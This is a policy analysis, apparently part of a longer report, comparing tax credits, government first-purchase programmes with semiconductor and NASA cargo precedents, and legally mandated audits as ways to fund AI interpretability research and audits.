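A tax credit is worth little to a company that owes no tax. An interpretability start-up that spends $10 million and earns a 20% credit is entitled to $2 million. American companies can carry unused credits forward, but if this one makes no taxable profit for five years and discounts future money at 15% a year, the credit is worth just under $1 million today. If it never makes a profit, the credit is worth nothing, although very young companies can set part of the general research credit against payroll taxes.

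Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could use the whole credit immediately. A credit without cash refunds would therefore help Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world, more than it helped the start-ups that supply Alphabet's competitors. Canadian evidence suggests that refunds lead small firms to do more research, but the British experience shows that they also attract fraud.

Universities and non-profits generally pay no tax on their research income, so the credit would not benefit them directly. They could benefit indirectly if it covered research that companies commissioned from them, as the fellow's phrase "investing in interpretability research" seems to allow. Congress could restrict the higher rate to such work. A contract with a university is harder to fake than a change in an engineer's job title, university researchers are more likely to publish, and contracted research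 responded most in Canada. The company could also give the university access to its model, which a federal grant cannot do. But the company would still choose the question, and would probably avoid questions with embarrassing answers.

### Letting companies choose

The main argument for a tax credit is that no agency has to choose which firms or projects to support. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues note that tax relief also involves less administration than grants and makes it harder for officials to favour firms with political connections. By 2018, 80% of OECD countries offered extra tax relief for research, up from 40% in 2000.

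The argument for a research tax credit has some force in interpretability, as the record of sparse autoencoders suggests. Developers know which problems their models have, and they can study internals that outsiders cannot see. A credit also needs no call for proposals, so once it is law, it can affect spending in the same tax year. But Congress would first have to pass it, because an agency cannot create a tax credit out of its existing budget.

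A research tax credit subsidizes a tool for making a chatbot more persuasive just as much as it subsidizes the general methods and replications that companies tend to neglect.

A rough calculation suggests that a credit would not be cheap enough to make up for this. Suppose that companies spend $200 million a year on interpretability (the true figure is unknown) and respond as the less cash-constrained British firms did. A 20% credit on all their interpretability spending would raise that spending by $52 million and cost the government about $50 million in tax revenue. If 30% of the increase were relabelling, as in China, the real increase would be about $36 million. The government could instead spend the $50 million on grants and require the results to be public. Some of the grant money would also replace private spending or raise salaries, but the government would know which research it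 had funded.

The credit looks better as a supplement for small firms with little cash, provided they can receive it as a refund and the total is capped. With those conditions, however, it requires most of the paperwork of a grant.

### Credits for companies that adopt interpretable AI

The adopters' credit would reach researchers only through extra sales of interpretable systems, and most of the money would be lost along the way.

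Suppose, with invented numbers, that businesses spend $1 billion a year on AI systems for high-stakes work, including $300 million on systems that would qualify for a tax credit. Suppose also that a 20% credit raises spending on qualifying systems to $400 million. The government gives up $80 million in revenue, of which $60 million goes to purchases that businesses would have made anyway. If suppliers put 5% of the extra $100 million in sales into interpretability research, the credit produces $5 million of research at a cost of $80 million. Suppliers might invest more in the hope of future sales, but they might also raise their prices and keep part of the credit.

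Someone would also have to decide which systems qualify. The fellow thought that requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model would help, but might not be enough to rank their efforts. If a system could qualify by displaying a plausible reason beside each answer, suppliers would add the display without changing the model. If it had to pass a blind audit, the credit would depend on the same test as an advance market commitment, but there would be no limit on what the government might have to pay.

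The credit would also not reach many of the users that advocates have in mind, because they pay no corporate tax. These include the army and the many American hospitals that are non-profits or belong to a state or local government. If the government wants its own agencies to use interpretable models, it has to buy them.

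## Government as first buyer

The federal government buys AI systems for its own agencies, so it could create demand for interpretability by changing what it orders. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that agencies could act as buyers of first resort for "interpretability platforms", or favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work.

A buyer of first resort pays the full price of an early product and uses it, whereas an advance market commitment mostly tops up what other customers pay. Under a purchasing preference, an agency that was going to buy an AI system anyway gives an advantage to the bidder whose system people understand better.

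A Department of Veterans Affairs office buying a model to sort benefit claims could act as a first buyer by also ordering an audit of the model's internals, perhaps from a supplier with no other customers. If it used a procurement preference instead, it would order no audit and would give some bidders extra credit. The audit fee goes directly to people who do interpretability work, while the preference rewards the model's vendor, which will spend more on interpretability only if it expects that to win contracts.

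Two American precedents suggest when early purchasing works: the integrated circuits the military and NASA bought in the 1960s and the cargo flights NASA began to arrange in 2006.

### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild devised the first practical ones in 1958 and 1959, but they cost far more than separate transistors. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) quotes a researcher who credits those two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production.

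The economist John Tilton estimated how the market then developed. In his estimates, the government share includes NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the armed forces.

| Year | Total sales | Average price | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% |
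| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

The government's share fell because private customers arrived. Its own purchases kept growing, from $4 million to about $115 million a year.

Other figures for the government's share are lower. Electronics World's *Integrated circuit industry* (1965) put the military market at about 65% of 1964 sales, and a table in Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) puts the government's share at 55% in 1965. By any of these figures, the government was the main customer in the early years.

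Early orders mattered because manufacturers learned by producing. Mowery cites Tilton's finding that costs fell by 20% to 30% each time cumulative output doubled. Dividing revenue by price suggests that companies had sold about 80,000 circuits by the end of 1962 and 244 million by the end of 1968, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. At that rate, a starting price of $50 would have fallen to between roughly 80 cents and $3.80 by 1968, and the actual price was $2.33. Learning could therefore account for the whole fall, although competition and better designs surely helped.

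The government paid for the expensive part of this process. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer programme used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million. The contractor for Minuteman II's guidance system bought $16 million worth of circuits in 1965, about a fifth of that year's sales.

### Orders compared with research contracts

The military also paid for research on smaller electronics, with much less success. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) puts government spending on integrated circuit research at $32 million between 1959 and 1964. Each of the armed services backed its own approach, and all of the approaches failed. The designs that succeeded came from projects at Texas Instruments and Fairchild without government support. Westinghouse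 moved about 50 professionals onto one of the failed approaches, and losing that many people would seriously hurt a field as small as interpretability.

Mowery thinks the prospect of large orders worked much like a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on meeting military requirements. Orders also went to different companies than research money did. In 1959 nine established firms received 78% of the government's semiconductor research money, but newer firms made 69% of the sales to the military. Officials could test the transistors they bought, but had to rely partly on a company's reputation when awarding research contracts.

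Three conditions seem to have made the purchases work. First, the military had a clear need that engineers could express in numbers, such as weight, power and failure rate. A 1952 study found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from operating satisfactorily. Second, the government made up most of the market, so suppliers built what it asked for. Third, it tolerated high prices, because even an expensive circuit cost little compared with a missile that missed its target.

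The military also insisted on second sources, so a supplier had to share enough design and production knowledge for another American company to make an identical part. This protected the military if one supplier failed, and it spread knowledge through the industry. An agency buying interpretability audits could require an auditor to teach its method to a competitor, which would reduce the secrecy that prizes encourage. The auditor would presumably charge more for this.

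Integrated circuits may not have needed the government as a buyer, since computer makers would probably have wanted them within a few years anyway. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute much of Europe's lag to weaker military and computer demand, but because both were weaker, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The government most likely sped up the arrival of a product that would have found a large private market without it, and nobody knows whether interpretability has such a market.

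A later programme went badly after the government had become a minor customer. In 1980, when the military accounted for roughly a tenth of American semiconductor sales, the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast circuits for weapons. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives. Mowery takes this as a sign of the government's limited influence in a commercial market. The comparison with the earlier case is imperfect because this was mainly a development programme rather than a purchase. But several commercial chipmakers were able to decline to take part because they had other customers.

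### Cargo for the space station

In 2006, NASA was planning to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. It offered up to $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler to develop rockets and cargo capsules.

NASA paid fixed amounts for milestones, such as completing a design review, testing an engine or raising a set sum from private investors. If the work cost more than expected, the company had to cover the difference. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the required private money, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million, or 15% of the award. NASA used most of the remaining money to fund a replacement, Orbital Sciences.

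In December 2008 NASA ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. Neither company had yet sent anything to the station. SpaceX first reached it in 2012 and Orbital in 2013.

NASA agreed to pay fixed amounts towards SpaceX's and Orbital's development costs, but it later added $118 million to each agreement to reduce the risk of failure. With these additions, it paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million. By NASA's account, private money covered more than half of the development costs.

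The savings seem to have been large. NASA estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion with the agency's traditional methods, or $1.7 billion with more commercial ones. SpaceX spent about $390 million, including the cost of a smaller predecessor. The $4 billion is a hypothetical figure from a model based on NASA's own expensive history, but SpaceX spent less than a quarter of even the lower estimate.

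NASA bought deliveries to the space station under conditions similar to those for integrated circuits. It could easily check whether a shipment of food had arrived. It was almost the only customer for such deliveries, and it agreed to pay an average of about $133 million a flight to SpaceX and $238 million to Orbital. SpaceX could also use the same rocket to launch commercial satellites, which gave it a reason to invest its own money.

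An agency could copy this structure for interpretability. It might pay an auditor first for reproducing a published result on an open-weight model, then for passing a small blind test, and then order 20 audits. If the auditor failed at the second stage, the agency would lose only what it had already paid. It would still need to judge the quality of the 20 audits, which is much harder than confirming that cargo reached a space station.

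### A small buyer of models and a large buyer of audits

The government is a minor customer for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts, while companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024. The appropriation equals about 0.7% of the companies' investment.

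The two figures measure different things, since agencies also buy AI with money from other budgets and corporate investment includes much besides sales to customers. But even if the government spent ten times as much, the ratio would be under 7%, lower than the military's share of the semiconductor market when its fast-circuit programme began. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. That is enough to pay for a fair amount of work, but probably not enough to persuade a company to redesign its main product.

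The market for interpretability is separate and far smaller. If agencies relied on 20 different models and had each one audited every three months at $250,000 per audit (invented figures), they would spend $20 million a year. That is just over 1% of the $1.7 billion, but it would probably make the government one of the largest customers for such work.

The two main products agencies could buy are audits and monitoring tools. An audit produces a report on one version of a model. A monitoring tool reads the model's internal activity as it handles each request and flags patterns associated with, for example, deception. Linear probes could make monitoring possible with little computation, and an agency would use the tool every day, which would give its makers the kind of feedback that the military gave chipmakers. Start-ups such as Goodfire sell interpretability tools, and universities and non-profits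 could carry out audits under contract. A developer could offer both products for its own models, but it would be checking its own work.

The need is less clear than it was in 1962. GAO asked officials at five agencies what made AI hard to buy and grouped their answers into six areas: access to experts, rights over data, slow purchasing procedures, vague requirements, testing, and cost. Testing comes closest to interpretability, but ignorance of a model's inner workings is not on the list. Officials may not know enough about the subject to raise it, but Air Force engineers knew without outside advice that vacuum tubes failed.

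### Access to the weights

The auditor needs the developer's cooperation, but the government would be only a small customer of the developer, even if it were a large customer of the auditor. Apollo's engineers could test a circuit once they had bought it, whereas an agency that pays for a chatbot usually receives only its answers, without access to the model's internals.

Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed in depth were for AI as a service, in which the vendor provides outputs on an ongoing basis. The model's weights, or parameters, normally stay with the developer, so an auditor hired by the agency would need the developer's permission to study the model's internals. An agency that chose an open-weight model could let any auditor study it, but the model might be less capable.

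An agency that wants access should therefore negotiate it before signing the contract. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they could not share the outputs of a damage-assessment system with federal and state partners because they had not obtained the rights when they awarded the contract. Another FEMA team saved time by using an existing contract, then found that it could not require the vendor to run certain tests after the award. Agencies that struggle to get permission to share outputs will probably find it harder to get permission to look inside the model.

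Agencies may also bargain for other things. Some experienced officials told GAO that the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms. That is sensible for an agency worried about changing vendors, but it leaves less bargaining power for obtaining what an auditor might need.

A July 2025 executive order on ideological neutrality in AI tells officials writing purchasing guidance to let vendors show transparency through documents and test results, and to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable. The order need not prevent audits, since an auditor could run experiments through a system like the National Deep Inference Fabric without receiving a copy of the weights. But a vendor could cite the order to refuse an audit.

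The audit would also go out of date. Vendors update commercial models continually, so a report on the version an agency bought in March may not describe the one it uses in September. The contract would have to include either a stable version or funding for a new audit after each major change.

### Counting opacity as a cost

The purchasing preference in the Federation of American Scientists memo would add to a bid's price if the vendor does not understand how its system works. This is reasonable in principle, because agencies already consider more than price and a system that fails unpredictably can be expensive even if its purchase price is low.

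Suppose one vendor offers a system for $10 million and another offers a better-understood system for $11 million. A serious failure would cost the agency $60 million. If the chance of such a failure is 5% with the first system and 3% with the second, the expected costs of failure are $3 million and $1.8 million. The better-understood system is then less expensive overall, at $12.8 million compared with $13 million. If its chance of failure is 4% instead, its total rises to $13.4 million, making it the more expensive choice.

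The choice between the two systems depends on a difference of one percentage point, which nobody can currently estimate from how well people understand a model. An agency could estimate the chance of ordinary failures by testing both systems from outside, but then it should use the test results directly. Opacity should count only for failures that tests miss, and the agency has no figures for those.

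The memo would deal with this by ranking systems, but no such ranking exists yet. A poor ranking could let a vendor with a famous research team charge more for a model that the team had barely studied. A losing bidder could also challenge the award, and the agency would then have to defend a score that specialists dispute.

Agencies also lack people who could apply such a score. VA officials told GAO that limited technical expertise had made it hard to set effective criteria for choosing among vendors on a project to automate decision support. According to GAO, officials struggled even to understand what AI would cost them. If the same officials had to add a dollar figure for opacity, they would probably be guessing.

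For high-stakes uses, an agency could accept bids only from vendors that agreed to let an independent auditor study the model's internals under agreed security rules. This would be easier to enforce than a requirement that the model be well understood, because officials would only have to check that the contract contained the clause. If every leading vendor refused, though, the agency would have to drop the clause or do without their systems, and its small share of the market would limit its power to insist.

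### What current purchasing rules ask for

The main federal guidance on buying AI is a memo that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. GAO's summary lists what the memo requires or recommends at each stage of a purchase. Before the award, agencies should consult a range of experts, research the market and encourage bids with clear prices and data that can be moved to another vendor. Contracts should protect government data and guard against dependence on one supplier. The memo also encourages agencies to test systems before and after buying them. GAO's list includes no preference for interpretable systems.

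The memo does not appear to rule one out either. It favours performance-based contracts, in which the agency states the result it wants and the vendor chooses the method. An agency could make a useful audit report one of those results. GAO notes that, for high-stakes systems, the memo also directs agencies to tell vendors early what transparency and documentation they must provide.

Some agencies can avoid the ordinary purchasing procedures. The Defense Department can use "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly exempt from the usual purchasing regulations, to pay for a prototype and then, under certain conditions, to order more. NASA used a similar kind of agreement for its cargo programme. These agreements suit a first buyer because ordinary contracts can be slow. VA leaders told GAO that one can take two years to award, and by then an auditor might have to study a completely different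 model. GAO warns that these agreements may reduce accountability and transparency, so an agency should at least publish its audit findings.

Early purchases are most valuable if other buyers learn from them. Under the April 2025 memo, agencies are expected to share what they learn through an online repository run by the General Services Administration (GSA). But GAO found that four agencies, including GSA, were not ready to do so because their policies did not require staff to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) explains that the memo's provisions take effect through each department's own policies. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

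GAO examined only 13 purchases at four agencies and did not choose them to represent the whole government. But the agencies include the Defense Department and GSA, which are likely to matter most to a programme of early purchases. As things stand, if one agency paid for an audit that missed a serious flaw, another might buy the same audit a year later. Before ordering many audits, the government should decide who will record what each one cost, what it found, and whether the system later failed in a way the auditor missed.

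### Making developers pay for audits

The government could also create demand by law. If ten developers each had to commission eight audits a year at $250,000 per audit, they would spend $20 million, as much as the agencies in the earlier example. The audits would cost society just as much, but developers and their customers would bear the expense, and taxpayers would pay only for enforcement. A legal duty could also solve the problem of access, because a developer required to commission an audit would have to let the auditor do the work.

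Illinois's audit law, SB 315, will direct money to interpretability only to the extent that auditors have to study the model itself. Auditors can usually use documents, interviews and test records to establish whether a developer followed its published safety procedures. That may be a valuable check on the company, but it creates no demand for interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders or the Jacobian lens.

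California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, which can help customers find auditors and help the state deal with dishonest ones. A register does not by itself require developers to hire an auditor, or auditors to look inside a model.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. From August 2026, it can enforce the rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore seek evidence from a model's internals, but the law does not require developers to produce it routinely. If the Commission never asks for such evidence, or asks only for test results, demand for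 interpretability will hardly change.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The internal controls concern the company's management, and a company could adopt all three measures without anyone studying what happens inside its models.

A legal duty also creates a conflict of interest if developers choose their own auditors. A randomised trial tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been hiring the auditors who measured their pollution. Researchers assigned auditors to plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. A regulator could likewise assign AI auditors and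 pay them using fees from developers. But it could not recheck an explanation of a model's behaviour as reliably as the Gujarat researchers could recheck a pollution reading with another instrument.

Requiring audits of every leading model's internals now would be premature. In AuditBench, tools that used internals often did worse than tools that didn't, so developers might pay for reports that added nothing to ordinary testing. A narrower law could require developers to give approved auditors secure access to internals without prescribing a method. Agencies could then buy audits with and without access to internals for a few of the models they already use, and see which kind catches more flaws before anyone makes either compulsory.
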